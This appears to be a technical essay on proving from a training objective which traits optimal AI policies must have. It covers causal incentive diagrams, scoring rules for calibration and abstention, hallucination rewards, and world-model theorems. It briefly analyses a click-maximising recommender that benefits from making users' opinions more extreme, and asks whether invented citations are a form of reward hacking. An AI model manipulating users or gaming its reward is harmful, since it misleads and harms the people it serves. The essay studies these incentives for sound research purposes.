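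*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found a similar order of preference among equally valid cues, with colour ahead of orientation. The paper's explanation is that far more of the possible network settings correspond to simple cues than to complex ones. If so, training with more seeds is unlikely to help much. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that changing the seed had no effect on the preference, but training a collection of models to differ from one another uncovered other solutions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. This steered networks towards one half of a picture or the other when both halves predicted the answer equally well.

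Different search methods can find networks that produce the same output in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same architecture that draw the same skull. The first evolved on a website called Picbreeder, where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked. The researchers trained the second to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. The pictures looked identical, but the evolved network represented the skull's left-right symmetry from its early layers onwards, while the trained network showed no symmetry before its final layer. Repeating gradient descent with more seeds might never have revealed that the evolved solution was possible.

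It therefore makes sense to vary the training method as well as the seed. If only the seed can be varied, it should at least change the initial weights. On Apicella and colleagues' non-image data, networks that differed only in the order of the examples agreed more than networks with different initial weights. Using the same initial weights for every run would have made the good solutions look more alike than they were.

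Sometimes the objective does explain why models agree. Language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, under a loss that is lowest only when their probabilities match the true ones, so models close enough to that optimum must make similar predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, after an earlier period of divergence, while those of smaller models did not. This fits the explanation, but the argument for agreement near the optimum rests on the loss itself and applies only to predictions, not to how the models compute them.

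## Proving from the objective that every optimal policy has the trait

To argue that models near the lowest loss must make similar predictions, we start from the loss and work out what any such model must do. We can often reason this way about other objectives before training anything, provided we know what the system observes, what it can do and how the reward depends on both. A diagram of causes and effects is sometimes enough to show that an objective doesn't require a trait, but showing that it does usually takes a calculation as well.

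### Drawing the objective as a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as points joined by arrows. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, one point is the decision, one or more are utilities (the quantities that the objective adds up), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the decision-maker observes that fact before deciding.

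In their example of the university that predicts applicants' grades, one chain of arrows is

race → school → quality of education → grade → accuracy.

The predictor's inputs are each applicant's school and gender, so both have arrows into the predicted grade, which is the decision. The predicted grade has an arrow into accuracy, which is the utility.

Race has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The predictor can respond to race without observing it, because a change of race can affect the prediction through the school.

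To find out whether a diagram allows a response incentive, we first discard inputs that can't help, keeping only the requisite ones. An input is requisite if it could still carry information about the utility once we know the decision and all the other inputs. To check this, we look for an unblocked path between the input and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A point where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path unless we know that point or something it influences. Any other point blocks the path only if we know it.

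Gender doesn't affect grades, so its only arrow goes to the prediction. From there, one path goes directly to accuracy and another goes back through the school. Knowing the prediction blocks the first path, and knowing the school blocks the second. Gender is therefore not requisite, and we delete its arrow. The school is requisite because it affects accuracy through education and grade, neither of which the predictor observes.

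Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of forward arrows still leads from the variable to the decision after these deletions. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, which still leads to the prediction through the school, but not on gender, which no longer leads anywhere.

Withholding the school from the predictor removes the path from race, and therefore the incentive. But information about race would now help the predictor, because race is correlated with the school. If the university later added an input that race influences, such as a postcode, the incentive could return.

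The original diagram has the opposite pattern. Giving the predictor an applicant's race wouldn't improve its predictions, because the applicant's school already provides all the relevant information, yet every optimal policy may respond to race. An auditor who checked only whether knowing race would improve accuracy would miss that possibility.

### Checking the numbers

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, and the numbers determine whether it is present. Suppose half the applicants come from school A and half from school B, and the predictor only has to predict whether each will pass or fail. If 80 per cent of applicants from A pass and 40 per cent of those from B do, the best policy predicts a pass for A and a fail for B, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Without knowing the school, the best policy predicts a pass for everyone and is right 60 per cent of the time.

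Withholding the school lowers the best attainable reward by 0.10, so the school is material. If some applicants would have gone to the other school had their race been different, every optimal policy also responds to race.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of B's students pass. Predicting a pass for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, and knowing a student's school can't improve on that. The arrows are the same and school is still correlated with grades, but the only optimal policy ignores school, so there is no longer a response incentive on race.

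If the diagram has no path, no choice of numbers can create a response incentive, so the method is better at proving that an objective doesn't require a response than at proving that it does. Both conclusions depend on drawing the right arrows. If gender did influence grades and the designer had left that arrow out, the conclusion about gender could be wrong. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the diagram alone can't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

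### When an objective requires influence

An objective can also make it useful to influence something. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a program chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks.

Suppose the program can show heated posts or calm ones. Heated posts make the user's opinions more extreme, and the user then clicks on them 50 per cent of the time. With unchanged opinions, the user would click on heated posts 30 per cent of the time and on calm posts 40 per cent. The best policy shows heated posts and earns 0.5.

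To test whether this policy benefits from changing the user's opinions, we keep the heated posts but imagine that the user has the opinions they would have had after seeing calm posts. Expected clicks fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A variable has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, this kind of substitution changes the expected utility. A diagram admits such an incentive when a chain of forward arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility.

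The decision must be able to influence the variable, and the variable must be able to influence the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why it isn't enough for the variable to be useful. A chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but this has no effect on its play if it can't make the opponent resign.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the policy for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. In the example, heated posts earn 0.3 and calm posts earn 0.4, so the best policy shows calm posts.

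Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee this result. If users with unchanged opinions had preferred heated posts, every optimal policy would still show those posts and make opinions more extreme as a side effect. The objective would then require the trait "makes opinions more extreme" without any instrumental control incentive on opinions. If we are worried about the effect itself, we have to check what the optimal policies do as well as which variables they benefit from controlling.

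### Scoring rules that require calibration

For some traits we can skip the diagram and calculate directly from the reward. Suppose a statement has a chance p of being true, and a forecaster reports a probability q. Under squared error, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the statement is true and q² if it is false, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the statement has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.22 for a report of 0.6 or 0.8.

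Plain accuracy depends only on whether the report is on the right side of 0.5, so reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all get the same score. Plain accuracy therefore allows calibration but, unlike squared error, doesn't require it.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability is among the best options, and strictly proper if it is the only best option. Only a strictly proper rule guarantees that every optimal policy is calibrated, rather than just some. Plain accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, so showing that a rule is proper isn't enough to show that it requires calibration.

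The formula also covers near-optimal policies. A forecaster's shortfall equals the average squared distance between the reports and the true probabilities. Every forecaster within 0.01 of the best is therefore off by at most 0.1 in root-mean-square terms, though it may be much further off on rare questions.

Calibration is necessary to minimise expected squared error, but it is not sufficient. Suppose half of all statements have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the other half have a 50 per cent chance, and the forecaster can tell them apart. A forecaster who always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, because 70 per cent of the statements are true, but has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second would reduce the penalty to 0.17.

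A language model usually chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore had to show that their reward, correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, doesn't favor bad answers given with low confidence. If a calibrated model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right.

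They also show that some other strictly proper rules fail here, including the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A calibrated answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. An optimal policy would therefore still be calibrated, but it would give a wrong answer to such a question.

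In their question-answering experiment, Damani and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained only on correctness scored 0.50, and the one with the squared-error penalty scored 0.69. On mathematics problems, their method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.26 to 0.10.

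### What next-word prediction requires

In pretraining, the early stage of training, language models mostly learn to predict text under a logarithmic loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this loss to show that pretrained models should be calibrated in a limited sense.

Suppose the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability make up 60 per cent of real text, but the model's probabilities for them add up to only 50 per cent. Scaling those probabilities up slightly, and the others down to compensate, would reduce the loss, so the model hasn't reached even a local minimum, a point where no small adjustment helps. This result is more useful than one about the global optimum, because training often reaches only a local one. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

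Kalai and Vempala prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model calibrated in this way must make some false statements about facts that it can't work out from its training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

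If the text contains no errors, a model that matches the text's true distribution exactly has the lowest possible loss and never says anything false, so the pretraining objective itself doesn't require false statements. The theorem shows that some falsehoods are unavoidable in the calibrated models we can expect to train, which learn from a limited sample.

### Grading that excludes abstention

Later training often replaces the prediction loss with a reward for correct answers. If that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never optimal, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct.

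This proof covers every kind of model, including those that can search the web. It assumes that the grader would accept at least one answer to each question. If a question has no acceptable answer, every response earns 0, so abstaining scores the same as guessing.

Now suppose each error loses L points. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than the 0 for abstaining only if

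p > L ÷ (1 + L).

The threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. The objective requires abstention when even the best answer falls below the threshold, and still excludes it when the best answer is above. Even a penalty of 0.003 makes a blind guess among 365 possible birthdays worse than abstaining.

A reward for calibration doesn't have the same effect. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that gives an answer with a 1 per cent chance of being right, and states that chance, earns 0.0001 on average. Guessing is therefore still better than abstaining if an abstention earns 0. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance by declining to answer needs to reward abstention separately.

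Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench doesn't grade replies as right or wrong. It uses a language model to score them out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some false statements, so "I don't know" could score below a partly false answer.

Developers use benchmarks mainly to compare models and choose between methods, so a benchmark's scoring rule may not be the training objective. The proof applies directly to training only when the training reward uses the same rule.

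### What training with different rewards does

Several groups have trained models with right-or-wrong rewards and with rewards that favour abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero with the right-or-wrong reward, but the model continued to abstain on a meaningful share of questions with the three-level one.

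The training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model can't learn from that group to prefer abstaining. The three-level reward scores the abstentions higher, so GRPO reinforces them.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, which gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced errors without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

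But making abstention optimal on the right questions doesn't guarantee that training will find the right policy. *KARL* (2026) also found that right-or-wrong rewards suppressed abstention, but reported a different problem with fixed three-level rewards, called abstention collapse. Most of the groups that affected how the model learned to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always gets the higher reward in such a group, even if the model could have learned to answer the question.

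*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training that stopped well short of the optimum. Its reward for short questions gives 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. If this were the whole objective, a policy could earn the maximum reward by abstaining on everything, and any answer with a chance of being wrong would be suboptimal. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2 per cent of the time and would have earned an average reward of about 0.73 under this rule. The model is more useful than the optimal policy, but we couldn't have predicted that from the reward alone.

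Kalai and colleagues told four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, as they should. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores on 4,326 factual questions, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

When GPT-5-mini was told that errors had no penalty, its abstention rate fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent. It had therefore been abstaining on some questions that it could have answered correctly, as we would expect from the proof.

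### Objections to the incentive explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing the reward can't stop language models from hallucinating, or confidently stating falsehoods. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns in text and has no internal way to detect that it lacks the facts. They conclude that a model can abstain reliably only if an external system checks each claim, and report that one such system prevented all false answers in their tests.

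This is partly a disagreement about the policy class. The rule for when to abstain assumes that the class includes policies that can tell likely answers from unlikely ones. If no transformer could do this, the best transformer would either answer every question or abstain on all of them, depending on its average accuracy.

The results of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* count against such a strong claim. After training, accuracy on the PopQA questions that the model chose to answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. Random abstentions wouldn't have produced this increase, and better knowledge doesn't explain it either, because overall accuracy fell slightly. But about 60 per cent of the attempted answers were still wrong, which is consistent with the weaker claim that better incentives alone won't eliminate hallucinations.

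Another objection is that a model may guess for some other reason, even if the objective makes guessing optimal. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether incentives explain invented references, using 900 questions and several versions of openly available models. The rate of invented references was 4.8 per cent in models with only pretraining and 56.7 per cent in models with further training.

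Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where inventing a reference was most tempting. It wasn't, although the larger version of the study had an 83 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the models with further training, but this could simply mean they had learned to follow instructions.

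Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes models to invent references would require changing the reward during training. *TruthRL* made that kind of change for abstention, which is good evidence that the reward affects whether models abstain. Invented references still need a similar experiment.

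## Proofs that capable agents must contain a world model

The proofs about calibration and abstention concern what a policy does. An objective that scores only behaviour can also require something inside the system, but this is harder to prove because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The most developed proofs of this kind concern models of the environment. The first paper to offer one proved much less than its title claimed, and later papers had to define the tasks and the word "model" more carefully.

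### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a regulator that is both successful and simple must model what it regulates. They thought this applied to brains too, which would have to learn by modeling their surroundings.

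In their proof, a system is in some random state, such as cold or mild weather. The regulator sees the state and picks an action, such as a heater setting. The state and action together determine an outcome, such as the room's temperature. The best regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are.

Suppose that in cold weather a regulator sometimes picks a setting that leads to 20 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 18. If 20 is the more common outcome overall, always picking the 20-degree setting would make the outcomes less spread out, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such randomising unnecessary complexity. An optimal regulator without it always takes the same action in the same state.

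Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model only because its actions are a function of the system's states, but a constant is also a function. If a well-insulated room stays at 20°C on the heater's lowest setting in any weather, a regulator that never touches the dial is optimal and counts as a model of the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same objection to constant regulators. It also repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C), which counts as good because the room's temperature has very low entropy.

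Even with this weak notion of a model, the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is wrong. They concede that optimal regulators with unnecessary randomness are not models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only some good regulators.

### Wentworth's repair

The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it never has to infer the state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first removes this assumption. If the regulator has only indirect evidence of the state, the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly as if it calculated how probable each state was and then acted on the result. But it might choose the same actions without calculating those probabilities, so Wentworth adds conditions under which it must store them.

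For example, suppose an agent looks at the sky in the morning and could work out the chance of rain from what it sees. At noon, when it can no longer see the morning sky, it learns the price of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains that afternoon. The best policy is to buy whenever the chance of rain is higher than the price in pounds.

If the price is always 50p, the agent has to remember only whether the chance of rain was above 50 per cent. If the price could be anything from 0 to £1, it has to remember more. For example, it has to store a 60 per cent chance differently from a 70 per cent chance, because they call for different decisions when the ticket costs 65p.

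Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- It receives information in stages and has to keep some of it until it decides.
- It keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two different beliefs about the system call for different decisions in at least one of them.

The agent's memory must then be equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the system, given the early information. In the example, the memory stores the chance of rain in some encoding.

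The condition that the agent keep as little information as possible is essential. Without it, an agent could store a photograph of the sky and work out the chance of rain at noon. It would make just as much money, so an objective that counts only money doesn't require the agent to store the probability itself. Wentworth's condition in effect adds a penalty for using memory to the objective.

Wentworth treats this repair as part of a wider programme. *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines a selection theorem as a result that describes what kind of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit will favour across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem can establish a property of all or most of the best agents without describing the process itself. The coherence theorems are a familiar example. They show that any strategy not dominated by another is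 equivalent to maximising expected utility. These too establish only that the agent behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences of a certain form.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is good enough at a varied set of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. Their proof doesn't require a penalty for using memory.

The environment has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads from the current state to each possible next state with a fixed transition probability, and the world model approximates all of these probabilities.

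The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2.

The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

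Now suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30 per cent of the time and then swings shut. We want to find this probability without watching the door. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens in ten pushes, so the only decision that matters is which button to press first. The best choice depends on k:

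| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

We ask about each k in turn and note where the robot switches from blue to red. An optimal robot switches at k = 3, and dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.4, for example, it may press red at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 0.6 × 0.62. We would then estimate 0.2. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete model.

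### How accurate the model must be

Testing a transition N times takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. Richens and colleagues' first theorem states that, for a transition with true probability P, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.105 at n = 51, which corresponds to 25 attempts. Quadrupling the attempts to 100 (n = 201) halves it to about 0.053.

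Agents with high failure rates must also contain an accurate model if they can handle deep enough goals. With δ = 0.9, an agent needs only a tenth of the best attainable chance of success, and the bound on the model's error falls to 0.105 at n = 451.

This claim covers every policy in a near-optimal set with tolerance δ, however the agent was built or trained. The tolerance applies to each goal separately, so an agent can't make up for failing at some goals by doing well at others. But the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal, because the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals, like those about the door, to estimate one transition.

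The theorem guarantees little about rare events. For a transition with P = 0.005, the error bound at n = 201 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0074, which is larger than the probability itself. Such a transition has a 61 per cent chance of never happening in 100 attempts, so even an optimal agent would choose "at most zero times" over "more than zero times", and we would estimate the probability as zero. If the rare event is dangerous, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent has taken it into account.

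Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000.

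These agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a model. It couldn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one, so we have to rely on the proof for that claim.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The second theorem in the same paper shows that some objectives don't require a world model. It concerns goals the agent must achieve in the next step, such as "make the light green now". An optimal agent takes the action most likely to succeed, so it has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

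Suppose one button turns the light green 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time. An optimal agent presses the first, and would do the same if the probabilities were 3 and 2 per cent. If the buttons worked equally well, either choice would be optimal, whether they worked always or almost never.

Richens and colleagues use such ties to prove that an optimal agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability. This rules out every procedure for recovering the model from the policy, not just the one in their first theorem. The choices still contain some information about which actions work better, but not enough to simulate the environment.

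The objective therefore requires a recoverable world model for one family of goals but not for the other, even when the environment, the actions and the agent's senses are the same. A developer can apply the first theorem to a system only if it performs well and its tasks include enough goals that depend on what happens over many steps.

Neither theorem is useful for single goals without a deadline, such as "reach the kitchen eventually". An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach every state in this kind of environment, so it achieves all such goals without knowing any of the probabilities. A long time horizon alone is therefore not enough to require a model. The either-or goals do require one, because the agent has to commit to one possibility before it sees what happens.

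Changing which situations an objective covers can also make it require more knowledge. If two lights always change together, an agent can predict and plan without knowing which one controls the other. Richens and colleagues note that the goals they study never require this knowledge, but adapting to changes in the environment does. An agent that had to cope after someone rewired the lights would need to know which light controlled the other.

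### Average performance and hidden states

The first theorem assumes that the agent meets its standard on every relevant goal, never chooses at random and sees the whole state. Nayebi relaxes all three assumptions by analysing bets.

Suppose an agent must bet on whether an event will happen, and the event has a 90 per cent chance of happening. Betting "yes" succeeds 90 per cent of the time and betting "no" 10 per cent. Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best attainable success rate that the agent loses. If regret is at most 0.05, the agent can bet "no" at most about 5.6 per cent of the time. If the event has a 55 per cent chance instead, the agent can bet "no" up to 27.5 per cent of the time with the same regret. Low regret therefore requires reliable predictions when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but allows many mistakes when the chances are nearly even.

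Regret can be averaged over many bets, so a few complete failures no longer invalidate the result, but the guarantee is weaker. Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. Nayebi's bound includes a term that depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink, because an agent with a good average may still have learned nothing about a few transitions.

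When the agent can't see the whole state, the bets are about what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a robot passes a red or a blue sign, equally often, and then reaches a door that always looks the same. The door opens 90 per cent of the time after a red sign and 10 per cent of the time after a blue one. If the robot's memory is the same after either sign, it has to bet the same way, so it wins half its bets on average. The best possible rate is 90 per cent, so the robot's regret is 0.44. Any robot with lower regret on these bets must remember something that distinguishes the two signs. Nayebi calls this belief-like memory.

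The memory need not contain the actual probabilities. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best yes-or-no bet in every case, so an optimal agent would behave identically in both. For the same reason, plain accuracy does not require calibration.

A task requires the probabilities only if it offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance works like varying the price of the rain ticket. If ten lotteries have evenly spaced chances of winning and the agent's average regret is 0.01, Nayebi's bound implies that the recovered probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15.

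These theorems apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. If nearly every event in the test has a 99 per cent chance of happening, an agent that always bets "yes" has almost no regret and doesn't need to predict anything. Nayebi excludes such cases by assuming that the test includes enough clearly likely events and enough clearly unlikely ones. Anyone applying the theorems to a real system has to check that its training tasks or tests meet this condition.

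### What an agent must know when it sees nothing

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' method more directly. The extended method covers agents that choose at random, but only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

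Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that reveal the probabilities. We can ask the robot to choose between one opening and several failures in a row, rather than asking about every possible number of openings. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, three failures in a row have a 34 per cent chance and four have a 24 per cent chance. An optimal robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures. Those two choices place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than 1/√n.

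The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. The agent can still achieve the goals because they have no deadline. After choosing a button, it can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only needs to know the door's probability, which it uses to choose the button.

The result depends on defining the goals by true states that the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal without noticing. If all states look the same and the goals are defined only by what the agent observes, an optimal agent needs no model. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow agents were penalised, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

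Nayebi's and Cifuentes's theorems thus require different things of an agent with limited senses. Nayebi's robot must remember which sign it passed because its bets depend on the sign, while Cifuentes's robot can forget everything after pressing the button. The claim "capable agents need a world model" is too vague to cover both cases, so we have to state which predictions the goals depend on.

A real agent is also unlikely to be good at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that this is generally impossible when the world is much larger than the agent. It proves that good performance on a small set of checkable goals is enough to certify part of the agent's world model. Outside that part, the agent's behaviour may reveal much less about what it has learned.

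### Containing a model and using one

The main objection to these theorems is that an agent may contain a world model without using it. Richens and colleagues accept this. They prove that the policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent plans with it.

The distinction arises because the observer does part of the calculation. To recover 0.3 from the robot, we ask it a series of questions, find where its answers change and divide by ten. A robot that looked up the right button in a table would give the same answers without calculating with 0.3. Similarly, a long enough tide table contains the information needed to work out the Moon's cycle, but someone can use it to find the next high tide without knowing that the Moon affects the tides.

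Still, the observer never looks at the door during the procedure, so anything they learn about it must come from the robot. This makes the result stronger than a proof that we can describe an agent as if it had beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that we could assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts entirely at random and has learned nothing about its environment.

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem of that weaker kind. Whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs partly depend on the observer's choices and may be trivial. The theorem therefore applies even to simple machines that regulate well with no apparent model, but it doesn't show that such machines know anything useful.

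*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of the difference between containing a world model and using one. The researchers studied an agent that controls a simulated arm and had trained only on goals about the arm's position. They extracted a model of how the arm moves from the agent's learned Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies performed almost optimally on goals about velocity, which the original agent had never trained on.

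The extracted model was therefore accurate enough to be useful for new tasks. But the researchers extracted it and trained the new policies, so the result doesn't show that the original agent could have used its knowledge to do those tasks itself.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between explicit and implicit world models. An agent with an explicit model can use it to predict the result of a given action and compare several plans before acting. An implicit model is a pattern of predictions built into the policy. It influences what the agent does, but the agent can't use it to run such simulations. Both kinds of agent could pass the tests in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

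We need to look inside the agent to find out which kind we have. If it uses an internal representation of the door, changing that representation should change its plans as if the door itself had changed. Researchers have tried this on trained agents, but such experiments show how a particular agent works rather than what the objective requires.

An agent that fails the behavioural test may still have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices don't meet the theorem's standard. Inspecting its internal activity might then reveal knowledge that isn't evident from its choices.

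How much this matters depends on what we want the model for. An engineer who wants to predict the effects of a robot's actions can extract a model from its choices and use it, whether or not the robot does. But to stop the robot from planning ahead by deleting its model, the engineer would need evidence that the robot has a separate model and plans with it, which the theorems don't provide.

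## Building a trait-free policy as a counterexample

We can refute the claim that an objective requires a trait by describing an optimal policy that lacks it. This takes four steps:

1. State the claim in full, including the objective, the situations it covers and the policy class.
2. Describe a policy in that class that lacks the trait.
3. Prove that its reward equals the best attainable in the class.
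4. Check that the trait is really absent and hasn't just changed its name.

The description only has to be precise enough for us to work out the policy's reward.

### A help desk that reads the history

The help desk that looks up past orders is a counterexample. Each question subtracts 0.2 from the score. A policy that sees only the customer's message has to ask about ambiguous requests, but one that also reads the customer's history can earn the maximum of 1 without asking, as long as the history always shows which order the customer means.

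The proof fails if the history is less informative. Suppose it settles 90 per cent of ambiguous requests and doesn't help with the rest. A policy that never asks is right on 95 per cent of ambiguous requests, because it guesses correctly on half of the unsettled ones. Half of all requests are ambiguous, so it averages 0.975 overall. A policy that asks only when the history doesn't help averages 0.99. The objective still requires some asking, but the necessity gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.015.

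If someone meant their claim to cover only policies whose only input is the current message, they can fairly reject the counterexample, because it has other inputs. But then their claim doesn't apply to a help desk with access to customer records.

The last step rules out a policy that replies, "Type 1 for the coat or 2 for the boots." That policy is asking, even though its reply isn't phrased as a question, because the customer has to supply the missing information. The policy that reads the history passes this check. Like policies that ask, though, it gets information from outside the message about which order the customer means. No policy can average more than 0.75 without such information, so the objective requires this broader trait, even though it doesn't require asking.

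### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

A utility function gives each outcome a number. An agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses an option whose average utility, weighted by probability, is at least as high as that of any other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both argued that capable agents will behave this way. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

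- An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents can therefore be represented as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus, the bus to a taxi and a taxi to the train, and will pay a penny for each switch to a preferred option. Starting with a bus ticket, the commuter pays to switch to the train, then to a taxi, then back to the bus, and ends up three pence poorer than if they had kept the original ticket. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

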